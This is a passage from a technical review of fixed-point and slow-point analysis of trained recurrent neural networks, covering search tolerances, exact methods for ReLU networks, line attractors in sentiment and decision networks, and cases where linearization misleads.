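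They then tested whether the slow points describe the computation by replacing the network with a succession of linear systems. After each input pulse, the simulation found the closest of 2,000 slow points, moved the state a little according to the linear system there, and repeated this for 20 seconds. After a pulse, the network has to store the new value and move the previous one into the place of the older value. The mean squared difference between the linear version and the real network was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous one. Always guessing zero for a number drawn evenly between −1 and 1 would give 0.33. The linear systems thus reproduced the storage well and the transfer only roughly.

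### Tolerance, starting states and input

A numerical search rarely reaches a q of exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff, and published choices differ by many orders of magnitude. Sussillo and Barak set the optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for the flip-flop. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts points with q below 10⁻¹⁰, and the fixed-point finder in the software library canns uses 10⁻¹² by default. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for inferring dynamics from recorded neural activity, uses 10⁻¹⁵ for an artificial network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex.

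The same cutoff is stricter in larger networks, because q adds up over units. If every unit changes by one millionth per step, q is 5 × 10⁻¹³ in a network with one unit and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in a network with 1,000. A cutoff of 10⁻¹² would accept the first state and reject the second. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses a more meaningful rule, accepting a point if its speed is orders of magnitude below the speeds the network reaches in normal behaviour.

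Whether mistaking a ghost for a fixed point matters depends on the claim. In the ghost example, the minimum of q is a²/4, so a cutoff of 10⁻¹² would count any ghost with a below 2 × 10⁻⁶ as fixed. The state would need more than 4,000 units of time to drift past such a ghost, so nobody could tell the ghost from a fixed point in a task that lasts 30 units. The mistake would matter a great deal for a claim that the network holds that state indefinitely.

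The choice of starting states determines which points a search can find. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds* starts from 1,000 states sampled during normal behaviour. The study of rhythm switching uses only six for each of its two rhythms (the average activity and five slightly disturbed copies), so it is likely to find only nearby points. Starting from normal runs makes sense for explaining normal behaviour, but it is a poor way to look for a target that the network adopts only in unusual conditions, because such a target may lie far from every sampled state. More starts help, but in a large network no practical number covers the space. Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth (2025), in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks*, note that in high-dimensional systems even the location of the fixed points is unknown.

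Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for the flip-flop and the moving average, because the pulses are brief and the analysis concerns the network's behavior between them. For the sine generator, they had to hold the input that specifies the frequency constant, because the relevant fixed points don't exist without it.

The choice of input can hide a target. In system B from the previous section, x moves to g. Suppose g is a constant input instead of part of the state. A search with g held at 3 then finds a single fixed point at 3, as in system A, where the weights set the endpoint. The analyst would have to repeat the search with other inputs to learn that the endpoint moves. If a target is instead stored in the state, a search at one constant input should find a range of possible endpoints.

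Holding the input constant to find fixed points is somewhat artificial when the input changes all the time. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) analyses a Continuous Thought Machine, a network that classifies an image over a series of internal steps called ticks. Freezing the conditions at one tick gives a single attracting fixed point, but the conditions change at the next tick and the fixed point moves. Over 128 images, the state was on average 41.4 units from the current fixed point and only 5.9 from the previous one, because each fixed point had moved by the time the state got close to it. Each fixed point correctly predicts where the state would settle if the conditions stopped changing, but they change throughout the task.

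### Software and benchmarks

Most researchers now use ready-made software for this search. The best-known package is FixedPointFinder, which Matthew Golub and David Sussillo released in 2018. The open-source software index ecosyste.ms dates the last change to its code to July 2024, but the package remains in use, and *JEDI* relies on a modified version. RNNToolkit offers similar functions for the programming framework PyTorch and can also draw the flow of states in two dimensions. These packages save work and can show that a state is slow, but they can't rule out other slow states that the search missed.

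A search for fixed points can miss some of them, which limits the use of its results as a benchmark. *JEDI* takes a network trained on MemoryPro, a task from the public collection Computation through Dynamics, and compares its fixed points with those of a model inferred from the network's activity. The same kind of search finds both sets, so a point missed in both networks will not count as an error. The paper also compares the two sets by eye, without computing a score.

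### Following a curve

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, follow a curve instead of running separate searches. They pick a direction c and consider all the states at which the network moves in that direction or exactly opposite to it, at any speed, including zero. These states normally form a curve, called a directional fiber. The fiber for any direction contains all the fixed points, because the network's speed at a fixed point is zero.

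In the ghost example, if c points along the x₁-axis, x₂ doesn't change anywhere on the fiber, so the fiber is the line x₁ = x₂. Along this line, x₁ changes at the rate x₁ − x₁² − 1/4 − a. With a = −0.3, the rate is zero at about −0.05 and 1.05, so following the line would find both fixed points. With a = 0.3, the rate never gets above −0.3, which proves that there are no fixed points, whereas minimizing q would have found only a ghost.

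A fiber can consist of separate pieces. The first section described a system with a saddle at (0, 0) and attractors at (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2). The fiber for the direction (1, 0) is a single line through all three points. The fiber for (−0.1, 1) has three pieces with one fixed point on each, so a walk from the saddle never reaches the attractors.

Katz and Reggia prove that if the matrix of connection weights is invertible, they can calculate a step length that keeps the walk on the curve without jumping to another part of it. They also calculate how much rounding error the computer could have introduced and reject any point whose remaining speed is too large to be caused by rounding, so the cutoff is not arbitrary. They do not prove that the walk finds every fixed point. In one network of 64 units, it found 694 that a standard search missed, but missed 476 that the standard search found.

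### Exact answers in piecewise-linear networks

We can solve for fixed points exactly if the network's units are simple enough. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, a network of ReLU units is exactly linear, so its state space divides into regions with one linear system each. To find a region's fixed point, we solve a linear equation, which usually has a single solution. The solution is a real fixed point if it lies inside the region, and only a virtual one if it lies outside, where a different linear system applies.

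The trouble is the number of regions. With M units there can be 2 to the power M, which is about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, get round this with an algorithm called SCYFI. It starts in a random region and solves the equation there. If the solution is virtual, it moves to the region where that solution lies and tries again. For example, take the one-unit network

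z(t+1) = 0.5 · z(t) − max(0, z(t)) + 1

In the negative region, the equation gives z = 2, which is virtual because it is positive. SCYFI then moves to the positive region, where the equation gives z = 2/3, a real fixed point. If we change the minus sign before max to a plus, the negative region gives 2 and the positive region gives −2. The search would then alternate between the two regions forever, so SCYFI limits the number of moves and restarts somewhere else.

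SCYFI finds exact fixed points and repeating cycles. In a network trained on the voltage of a cortical neuron, it found a stable cycle of 39 states that corresponds to the neuron's spikes. Given enough restarts, it almost surely finds every fixed point and cycle. But Eisenmann and colleagues proved that it does so quickly only under certain conditions on the network, and they have no such proof for other networks, so a run of limited length may miss some.

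*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that is guaranteed to find every fixed point, but for a narrower class of networks. In a low-rank network, the connections confine the state to a few dimensions, so it can reach only a small fraction of the linear regions. With 100 ReLU units and two dimensions, each unit draws one line across a plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, which a computer can easily check. On a network with 17 fixed points, SCYFI generally missed some when given the same amount of computation, although Pals and colleagues note that SCYFI could be faster in other cases.

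Recent work extends these exact methods. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) adapts SCYFI to continuous time and compares the results with the known fixed points of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) uses the fact that each region normally holds at most one fixed point to work out how small a network can be. A network needs at least Q regions to reproduce Q fixed points, and so at least log₂ Q ReLU units, rounded up. A network with the flip-flop's 26 fixed points would need at least five units. The bound is also a useful check on a search, because a search that reports more fixed points than the network has regions must have counted some twice or accepted slow points.

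A list of fixed points doesn't show how far each basin extends, so an analyst can't use it to predict which disturbances the network will return to an attractor from. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-based RNNs*, find the boundaries between basins by starting from the saddles that SCYFI finds and tracing the surfaces of states that converge to them. Inside the saddle's own region, the surface is flat and can be calculated exactly from the eigenvectors. The algorithm samples points on it, runs them backwards into neighbouring regions, fits the next piece of surface there, and continues outwards. This requires each state to have only one possible previous state, which training may have to enforce.

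### Training a network to be easier to analyse

Even with a complete list of fixed points, the analyst has to decide which one to linearize around for each state. Analysts usually choose the nearest one, but small errors can add up to large ones. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, could use standard linearization to predict only one step ahead, because over many steps the predicted trajectory diverged from the real one.

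An alternative is to train the network together with a linear approximation of itself. A small additional network takes the current state and returns a point to linearize around. Besides good performance by the original network, training rewards good performance by the linear version, points that are nearly fixed, and closeness between the two versions. After training, the linear version could run through whole trials by itself with much less error than standard linearization made in a single step.

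On a version of the 3-bit memory task, however, joint training changed the mechanism. A network with ordinary training had stable points for the memories and saddles between them, much like the original flip-flop network. The jointly trained network used eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the finished weights of an ordinary network, the network switched from saddles and stable points to the same marginally stable solution. On a task of adding up evidence, the two kinds of training produced much the same fixed points. Joint training can therefore produce a network that is easier to understand, but it is a risky way to find out what an existing network does, because it may change how that network works.

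## What do line attractors in trained networks do, and are they really there?

Line attractors are especially relevant to the search for goals because a stored target, like the one in system B, appears as a line of fixed points. Searches for slow points have found such lines in many trained networks, and some of the clearest are in networks that only process reviews.

### Adding up the words in a review

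In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Niru Maheswaranathan, Alex Williams and colleagues trained networks to label reviews as positive or negative. They used a plain ("vanilla") recurrent network and three designs with gates: the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN. Gates are learned controls over how much of the old state each unit keeps. The training data were 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

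The researchers' main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions captured about 90 per cent of the variation in its state across 1,000 test reviews. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" moved the state in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly moved it. With no input, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps, wherever it started. The researchers searched for slow points at zero input and found about 500 along a curve, which ran in the same direction as the weights that turn the state into a prediction.

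The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of around 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. If each word is one token, about 84 per cent of the first word's effect along the slowest direction remains at the end of the review, compared with about 17 per cent along the other two.

Linearization also describes which words count. Along the slowest direction, a word that the network reads k steps before the end changes the final state by

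λᵏ · (ℓ · Jx) · r

Here Jx is the immediate change that the word x makes to the network's state. The left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of that change lasts, and the right eigenvector r is the direction in which the network stores it. Because λ is close to 1, a word's lasting effect hardly depends on when the word came. The lasting part, ℓ · Jx, had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral ones. Since r pointed along the line, the network's position on the line was a running total of the sentiment of the words it had read.

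A bag-of-words model also keeps a running score, adding up a fixed value for each word regardless of word order. On Yelp it was right 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 95.8 per cent for the best network. On IMDB it was right 88.5 per cent of the time, more often than any of the four networks.

The line attractor only partly explained even the main example. Linearizing around the nearest slow point predicted the next state with an error of about 10 per cent, but the errors built up over a review, and the linearized network classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the poor classification came from the approximation, not from a lack of power in linear models. The mechanism was also not quite universal, since the vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

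### "Not bad"

A running score cannot explain how a network processes "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) studies this problem in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review cut the GRU's accuracy by about 4 per cent, so the network was using word order.

They began with an invented language in which words were worth between −2 and 2 points. Two extra words modified the others. One doubled the value of the next word, and the other reversed the signs of the next four. A network trained on this language had a line attractor for the score. The modifying words pushed the state off the line, in directions where later words had a different effect. The state stayed off the line for one step after the doubling word and four steps after the reversing word.

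To find such modifiers in English, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's sensitivity to what came next. The method picked out "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as "zero", which makes sense in reviews that give "zero stars". "Not" and "extremely" each pushed the state off the line, and the state returned to it over 5 to 10 tokens.

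Almost all of the modifiers' effect lay in a single plane outside the two directions that dominate the network's activity, so the usual two-dimensional picture would not show it. When the researchers removed the state's component in this plane at every step, the network stopped handling modifiers but still added up the score. This is stronger evidence than the geometry alone that the network uses the plane to handle modifiers. They also added modifiers to the bag-of-words model, together with extra weight for words at the beginning and end of a review, and its accuracy rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent. The GRU's accuracy was 95.84 per cent, so these additions account for about 90 per cent of its advantage over the original bag-of-words model.

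### Seven kinds of request, three attractors

Other text classifiers have a different structure. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained networks on SNIPS, a collection of requests to voice assistants that fall into seven kinds, such as playing music or rating a book. Starting from more than 25,000 visited states, with the input at zero, they found isolated attractors and saddles:

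| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The paper describes a saddle between each pair of attractors in the 10-unit GRU, but this can be true only of neighbouring attractors. The five attractors make ten pairs, and there are only six saddles of the right kind.

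None of these networks has a separate attractor for each kind of request, though Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues later confirmed that the states at the end of a sentence form seven well-separated clusters. The search found three attractors in the 16-unit GRU, so an analyst who took the attractors to be the possible answers would count three instead of seven. Unless the search missed some, several kinds of request would end up at the same attractor if the network kept running without input. The network classifies them correctly only because it gives its answer at the last word, before the differences disappear.

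Conversely, a line attractor can arise in a network that pursues no goal, as it does in the sentiment networks. Their line attractors are about as clear as any in a trained network, and moving the state along the line changes the network's classification. But the position on the line only records the words so far, and nothing the network does affects later words or anything else outside the network.

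### Choosing which evidence counts

The best-known line attractor in a trained network comes from a decision task. Valerio Mante and colleagues (2013) showed monkeys a cloud of coloured, moving dots. A cue indicated whether to report the direction of motion or the colour, and the experimenters recorded neurons in and around the frontal eye field. They also trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. The network received one number for motion, one for colour, and a signal indicating which was relevant. Its output had to go to +1 or −1, matching the sign of the relevant number.

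Both numbers reach the network in both contexts, so something has to stop the irrelevant one from affecting the decision. Mante and colleagues found a line of slow points with a stable point for each choice. On their account, evidence pushes the state off the line, and the context determines where along the line it comes back. A simplified version has three variables:

a′ = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂

b₁′ = −b₁

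b₂′ = −b₂

Here a is the position along the line, and b₁ and b₂ are the displacements that colour and motion cause. A flash of colour that sets b₁ to 0.15 will move a by 0.15 · c₁ by the time b₁ has decayed to zero. If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0, colour moves a and motion does not. Swapping the two values reverses this. The left eigenvector for the line is (1, c₁, c₂), so a change of context rotates this vector without moving the line.

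The context might instead change how strongly colour enters the network. If e is that strength and the flash sets b₁ to 0.15 · e, the final shift is 0.15 · c₁ · e, and we can't tell from the shift alone whether the context changed c₁ or e. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* claims more generally that classical analysis of neural dynamics cannot distinguish between the main candidate mechanisms for this task.

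### Spectral submanifolds

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, including Mante, dispute that the line attractor exists. They analysed a 100-unit network that performs the same task, using a tool that co-author George Haller helped develop for mechanical engineering.

They object that a search for slow points depends on an arbitrary cutoff, and that a linear approximation around one fixed point can never include a second isolated one. Their alternative is the spectral submanifold, a curved version of an eigenvector direction (or of a plane of several directions). In a linear system, a state that starts on an eigenvector's line through the fixed point stays on it. In a nonlinear system, the line usually bends into a curve that touches it at the fixed point. Take this example:

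x′ = −x

y′ = −4.5y + x²

The fixed point is (0, 0), and the slow direction is the x-axis. A state on the x-axis leaves it because x² pushes y upwards, but a state on the curve y = 0.4x² stays on that curve. Other trajectories follow y = 0.4x² + C|x|⁴·⁵, where C depends on the starting point. All of these curves touch the x-axis at the fixed point, but only the one with C = 0 is perfectly smooth. The spectral submanifold is this smoothest curve.

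A state that starts at (1, 1) is 0.6 above the curve, but the gap is less than 0.03 by the time x has fallen to 0.5. So after a short time, the single equation x′ = −x describes nearly all the remaining motion in this two-variable system.

The same idea can reduce 100 variables to one, the position along a curve. Such a curve exists if the fixed point has no eigenvalue with a real part of zero and the eigenvalues avoid certain whole-number relationships. Marraffa and colleagues fit the curve to simulated trajectories, along with a polynomial that describes the motion on it. The polynomial can be zero at several places, so one equation can cover several fixed points. Researchers still have to choose, for example, the number of dimensions and the degree of the polynomial, and the method needs at least one fixed point to start from.

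### One stable point, then three fixed points

Before the dots appear, the network receives only the context signal. Marraffa and colleagues found a stable fixed point near the state where every trial starts. The network's state approaches this point much more slowly along one direction than along the others, so it quickly reaches a curve that follows the slow direction and then creeps along it to the fixed point. They conclude that the "line attractor" is this curve, and that its slow points are states the network passes through on the way to a single fixed point. The stable points for the two choices also exist during this period, but the state doesn't enter their basins. Training required only a constant output before the dots appeared, which one stable point is enough to produce.

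With the sensory input on, there are two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. All three lie on one curve, and a simple equation gives the idea:

η′ = (η − b)(1 − η²)

Position along the curve is denoted η. The dynamics have stable points at η = −1 and η = +1, and an unstable point at η = b that forms the boundary between them. If a trial starts at η = 0, the state moves to +1 when b = −0.2 and to −1 when b = 0.2. The input can therefore determine the choice by moving the boundary, without pushing the state across it.

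Marraffa and colleagues found this kind of change in the network. When the relevant input was 0.036, its push along the curve pointed towards the wrong choice, but the state still went to the correct one because it had started in that choice's basin. This contradicts the idea that the direction of the push settles the decision. Changing the irrelevant input between −0.036 and 0.036 made no significant difference. They also gave the two inputs opposite signs and gradually changed the context signal from one setting to the other. The number of fixed points stayed the same, but the boundary moved across the starting area and reversed the choice halfway through.

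They also varied the relevant input from −0.15 to 0.15. The stable points for the two choices stayed in place, but there were four bifurcations between −0.015 and 0.020. Two of them each created a pair of fixed points, and in the other two a pair merged and vanished. This range includes the weakest inputs in training, −0.009 and 0.009, so an analyst who looked only at strong inputs would have missed fixed points that exist during some normal trials. An attracting curve remained across the full range from −0.15 to 0.15.

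The two accounts predict different outcomes when evidence is interrupted. If the dots appear briefly and then vanish, leaving the state a little way towards one choice, a true line attractor would keep it there. In the reanalysed network, the state would slide back towards the central stable point unless it had already entered the basin of one of the choices. How soon the difference would be noticeable depends on the slowest eigenvalue.

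Marraffa and colleagues give a similar account of a ring attractor, a line attractor whose ends join, in a 256-unit network that has to remember an angle. The apparent ring of fixed points contains only two, one stable and one unstable, and a curve runs from the unstable point to the stable one on each side. If the delay went on forever, almost every remembered angle would drift to the same value.

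### Why exact lines break and slow ones survive

An exact line attractor is unlikely in any trained network. In continuous time, a line of fixed points needs an eigenvalue of exactly zero, as the two-unit example in the first section showed, and training changes the weights at every step. An isolated attractor usually survives a small change in the weights, because its eigenvalues only have to stay below zero.

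Ságodi and colleagues tested this with a six-unit model of a fruit fly's internal compass, which represents the fly's heading with an exact ring of fixed points. Small random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. The number depended on which weights changed and in what proportion, not on the size of the change. The ring remained as a slow manifold, as their theorem predicts.

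Such a slow manifold can still do a line attractor's job for a limited time. Ságodi and colleagues prove that the average error in the stored values after a time t is at most

t × (the highest speed along the manifold)

In the two-unit example, weakening the inhibition from 1 to 0.99 made the stored difference fade at 1 per cent per unit of time. A stored difference of 0.2 initially fades at 0.002 per unit of time, so the error after 10 units can be at most 0.02. The actual error is 0.019. After 100 units the difference is 0.074, and after 500 it is almost zero.

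They also prove a converse. If a slow manifold is bounded and attracts strongly enough, and nothing on it moves faster than some speed η, then a change of at most η to the network's dynamics would turn it into an exact continuous attractor. This is why they keep the idea of a continuous attractor even though no real network has one. A brain or an artificial network only needs to be close to one for as long as the task lasts.

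They then trained networks either to track a heading from its rate of turning or to remember the position of a target on a circle. They used LSTMs, GRUs and three types of vanilla network with 64, 128 or 256 units, and trained ten networks for each combination. Every solution contained a slow manifold of the right shape, usually a ring with isolated fixed points on it. Some networks had limit cycles instead of fixed points, so their states kept moving slowly.

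On the heading task, networks with different numbers of fixed points could be equally accurate for the 256 steps of training but differ in accuracy afterwards. The average final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of stable points, as expected if the stored angle drifts to the nearest one. In a network with a limit cycle, the stored angle can eventually be wrong by up to half a turn.

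Marraffa et al. and Ságodi et al. therefore agree on most of the mathematics. Both reject an exact line or ring of fixed points in a trained network, and both find an attracting manifold that survives small changes. They differ mainly over whether "continuous attractor" is a useful approximation or a misleading name. How fast the state moves along the manifold and where it stops matter more than the name.

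### Four ways to remember

Slow manifolds are also not the only way to store information. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained a large number of networks to receive a pattern, hold it through a delay, receive a second pattern, and respond to the sequence. To see how a network held the first pattern, they stopped the trial at the end of the delay and let the network run on by itself. They classified 1,524 networks in this way:

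| Mechanism | Networks | What the state does if the delay continues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | Stays at the fixed point that stores the memory |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 | Drifts to one fixed point, whatever the pattern was |
| Limit cycle | 182 | Approaches a repeating loop |
| Mixed | 105 | Approaches a fixed point or a loop, depending on the pattern |

The indirect network that Ghazizadeh and Ching examine most closely has only one stable fixed point. The memory is in the slow path towards that point, and the point itself stores neither the memory nor the answer. A list of attractors would therefore contain no information about the remembered pattern.

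When Ghazizadeh and Ching lengthened the delay, the direct networks kept working because their memories were stored at stable points. The indirect networks worked with delays up to twice as long as in training, beyond which their memories gradually faded. The indirect networks were better at handling noise in the first pattern. They tolerated noise with more than ten times the variance of the pattern itself, while the direct networks failed with modest noise. In the direct networks, noise accumulated while the pattern was arriving and pushed the state into the wrong basin of attraction, so the basins, which usually protect a memory from noise, preserved the wrong memory.

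The counts in the table don't show how common each mechanism is in general. Ghazizadeh and Ching deliberately varied the networks' initial settings, which affected the mechanisms that formed. For example, strong feedback from the output favoured direct fixed points, whereas weaker feedback led to indirect ones and limit cycles. The training method also encouraged a steady readout of the memory during the delay. But the results show that networks trained on the same task can use different mechanisms, so success on the task doesn't reveal which one a network uses.

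### How long does a stored target last?

A slow drift makes a stored target harder to identify, because the target may be real for the length of a task and disappear afterwards. System B had a target g that stayed wherever an experimenter put it. Suppose g instead drifts slowly back to 3:

x′ = −2(x − g)

g′ = −0.001(g − 3)

If an experimenter moves g from 3 to 5, x follows within a few units of time, and g is still 4.94 after 30 units. In a task of that length, the system is retargetable in practice, and a little noise would make it indistinguishable from a system with an exact line attractor. But g falls to 3.74 after 1,000 units and 3.01 after 5,000. In the long run, the system behaves like system A, which always returns to an endpoint that its weights determine.

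Strictly, this system has no line attractor, because (3, 3) is its only fixed point. Whether that matters depends on how long the claim is supposed to hold, as with the ghosts in the previous section.

An analyst who claims to have found a stored target should therefore say how long it lasts, and can check by lengthening the delay, as Ghazizadeh and Ching did. If the value fades, the analyst should also find out where it settles, because the system will go there once the stored target no longer has any influence.

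## When does linearization give the wrong picture?

Most of the evidence so far about attractors, saddles and stored targets has come from eigenvalues calculated at one state under one constant input. A working network may move far from that state, and its input may keep changing. Even when the linear description is exact, its eigenvalues can be a poor guide to how long a disturbance or memory lasts.

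### Directions with an eigenvalue of zero

The usual justification for linearization is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which applies to fixed points where no eigenvalue has a real part of zero (or, in discrete time, a magnitude of 1). Close enough to such a point, a continuous change of coordinates turns the network's trajectories into those of the linear system, so the two have the same number of attracting and repelling directions. The theorem doesn't give the distance within which this holds. The change of coordinates can also bend trajectories so much that spiralling into a point counts as equivalent to moving straight into it.

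A line attractor doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the eigenvalue along the line is zero. Compare three systems with one variable:

x′ = 0

x′ = −x³

x′ = x³

At x = 0 all three systems have a slope of zero, so they have the same linearization, in which every state is a fixed point. That is correct only for the first system. In the second, a state that starts at 0.1 moves back towards zero and takes 150 units of time to get halfway. In the third, it moves away from zero and doubles in 37.5 units. An analyst who looked only at the eigenvalue would conclude that all three can store a number. Storing a target requires a direction with a zero eigenvalue, so the theorem offers no guarantee in the case that matters most when searching for goals.

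Training almost never produces an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the theorem nearly always applies to a trained network, but perhaps only in a tiny region around the fixed point. For example, linearizing x′ = −0.001x + x³ at zero gives an eigenvalue of −0.001, so in the linearized system any stored value fades with a time constant of 1,000. But the full system has two more fixed points, at about ±0.032, and a state that starts beyond them moves away from zero.

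One remedy is to work out the next terms along the slow direction. The fast variables have to be part of this calculation, because they can feed back into the slow one:

x′ = xy

y′ = −y − x²

The eigenvalues at (0, 0) are 0 and −1. Since y quickly settles onto a curve close to y = −x², called a centre manifold, the slow variable x follows x′ ≈ −x³ and the fixed point attracts nearby states. If the last term is +x² instead, x follows x′ ≈ x³ and the fixed point repels them, although the Jacobian is the same. In a large network, it is often easier to start the network at several points along the slow direction and measure which way it drifts. The theorem that Ságodi and colleagues use allows an eigenvalue of zero along the line, but it shows only that a slow manifold survives, not how the state moves along it.

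### States far from the fixed point

A linear system with a stable fixed point has one basin of attraction, the whole space. The one-unit network with w = 2 has two basins. At its upper attractor, 0.958, the slope is about 0.17. If the unit starts at −0.1, linearization around that attractor predicts that its next value will be 0.78 and that it will converge to 0.958. The real unit goes to −0.197 and converges to −0.958.

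Some networks never come near the fixed point that an analyst uses to explain them. Suppose a state circles the origin at a distance r, with

r′ = r(1 − r²)

and turns at a rate of 1 + 2r² radians per unit of time. The eigenvalues at the origin are 1 ± i, so the linear system spirals outwards forever at 1 radian per unit of time. The real state settles into a loop at r = 1 and turns three times as fast. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network the central fixed point did predict the frequency, but they had also checked that the linear term dominated along every loop.

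An analyst can detect this problem by running the linear system through a whole trial and comparing it with the network. The analyst can also linearize around the trajectory itself instead of around fixed points. Multiplying the Jacobians at every state along the trajectory shows how a small difference between two runs changes over many steps. For the one-unit network starting at 0.1, the first five slopes are 1.92, 1.72, 1.19, 0.54 and 0.25, so the difference between two nearby runs grows almost fourfold in three steps, then shrinks to about half its original size after five. Another alternative is to fit spectral submanifolds, as Marraffa and colleagues did for Mante's network.

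### Inputs that keep changing

In the Continuous Thought Machine, each fixed point moved before the state could reach it. A simpler case is

x′ = −x + sin t

If we freeze the input at time t, the fixed point is at sin t. From any starting point, the actual state converges to (sin t − cos t)/2, which swings only between about −0.71 and 0.71 and runs an eighth of a cycle behind the fixed point. When the fixed point peaks at 1, the state is at 0.5.

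The attractor in this example is a single trajectory to which all the others converge. Mathematicians define such attractors in general by fixing the present moment, imagining that the system started earlier and earlier, and asking which states it could be in now. They call the set of these states a pullback attractor. If it contains only one state, the network's current state depends only on the inputs it has received, not on where it started. The network can still store one bit while its input changes if two separate states are possible.

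Fixed points computed for a constant input can make a memory seem to disappear when it doesn't. With w = 2, the one-unit network can keep a stored negative value through a brief input of 0.6. A unit that starts at −0.958 needs twelve steps to cross zero under this input, and if the input returns to zero after eleven steps or fewer, the unit goes back to −0.958. An analyst who looked only at the fixed points might conclude that the input erases the value, because the network has only its upper attractor while the input is held at 0.6.

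Eigenvalues calculated separately for each input can also make an unstable network seem stable. For example, suppose two units have connections that depend on the input. Under input A, unit 1 takes twice the previous value of unit 2, and unit 2 goes to zero. Under input B, the roles are reversed. If the input stays constant, both units reach zero within two steps. But if the inputs alternate, starting with A, a state of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0). The state doubles in size at every step, although every eigenvalue of both Jacobians is zero. LSTMs and GRUs could have the same problem, because their gates also let the input change how strongly units affect each other.

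The remedy is again to multiply the Jacobians along the trajectory, this time computing them with the inputs the network actually receives. The average logarithm of the growth per step is called the Lyapunov exponent, and in the alternating example it is ln 2, or about 0.69. A negative exponent means that runs that start close together converge, as they do around a stable fixed point.

An input that the analyst doesn't know about causes a different error, because activity that persists under a steady input can look like activity that sustains itself. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) studied this in a simulated zebrafish whose wiring was completely known. The fish watched moving stripes, and the task was to predict the activity of 36 neural units. Even the true model predicted worse than a simple forecast based on average past activity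 when it wasn't given the stripes as input. The model's activity died away, while the recorded activity continued because the fish was still watching the stripes. An analyst who ignored the stripes and chose the most accurate model would therefore reject the true one.

### Disturbances that grow before they fade

Two negative eigenvalues make a fixed point stable, but they don't mean that every disturbance starts shrinking immediately. Consider

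x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂

x₂′ = −1.5x₂

The eigenvalues are −1 and −1.5. If the state starts at (0, 1), then x₂ decays steadily, while

x₁ = 20(e⁻ᵗ − e⁻¹·⁵ᵗ)

This rises to about 2.96 at t = 0.81, and x₁ doesn't fall below 1 again until about t = 2.7.

The state grows at first because the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−20, 1), point along lines less than three degrees apart. The starting state is 20 times the first plus the second, so two large contributions almost cancel. The second fades faster, and as it does, it cancels less of the first, so the state grows. Mathematicians call a matrix non-normal if it doesn't have a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. With perpendicular eigenvectors this cancellation can't happen, and if all the eigenvalues are negative, every disturbance shrinks from the start.

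Such growth matters for any claim that a network resists disturbances. Suppose these equations describe a nonlinear network near an attractor whose basin ends at x₁ = 1. A push of 0.4 to x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged at first, but the linear system predicts that x₁ will then climb to about 1.19. That would take the state out of the basin, even though every eigenvalue is negative.

This is easy to check when the Jacobian is known. The largest eigenvalue of the average of the matrix and its transpose is the fastest rate at which any disturbance can initially grow, which here is about 3.76. The left eigenvectors also help, since they measure how much of a push goes into each direction. For the eigenvalue −1, the left eigenvector is (1, 20), so a push on x₂ puts 20 times as much activity into the slower direction as an equal push on x₁.

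### A memory without a slow direction

A longer chain of one-way connections can use this kind of growth to hold a memory. In the simplest version, each unit receives input only from the one before it:

z₁′ = −z₁

zₙ′ = −zₙ + zₙ₋₁

The connection matrix has only zero eigenvalues, because activity never returns to a unit it has left. Each unit also decays on its own, so every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is −1. The usual interpretation is that no activity lasts much longer than one unit of time.

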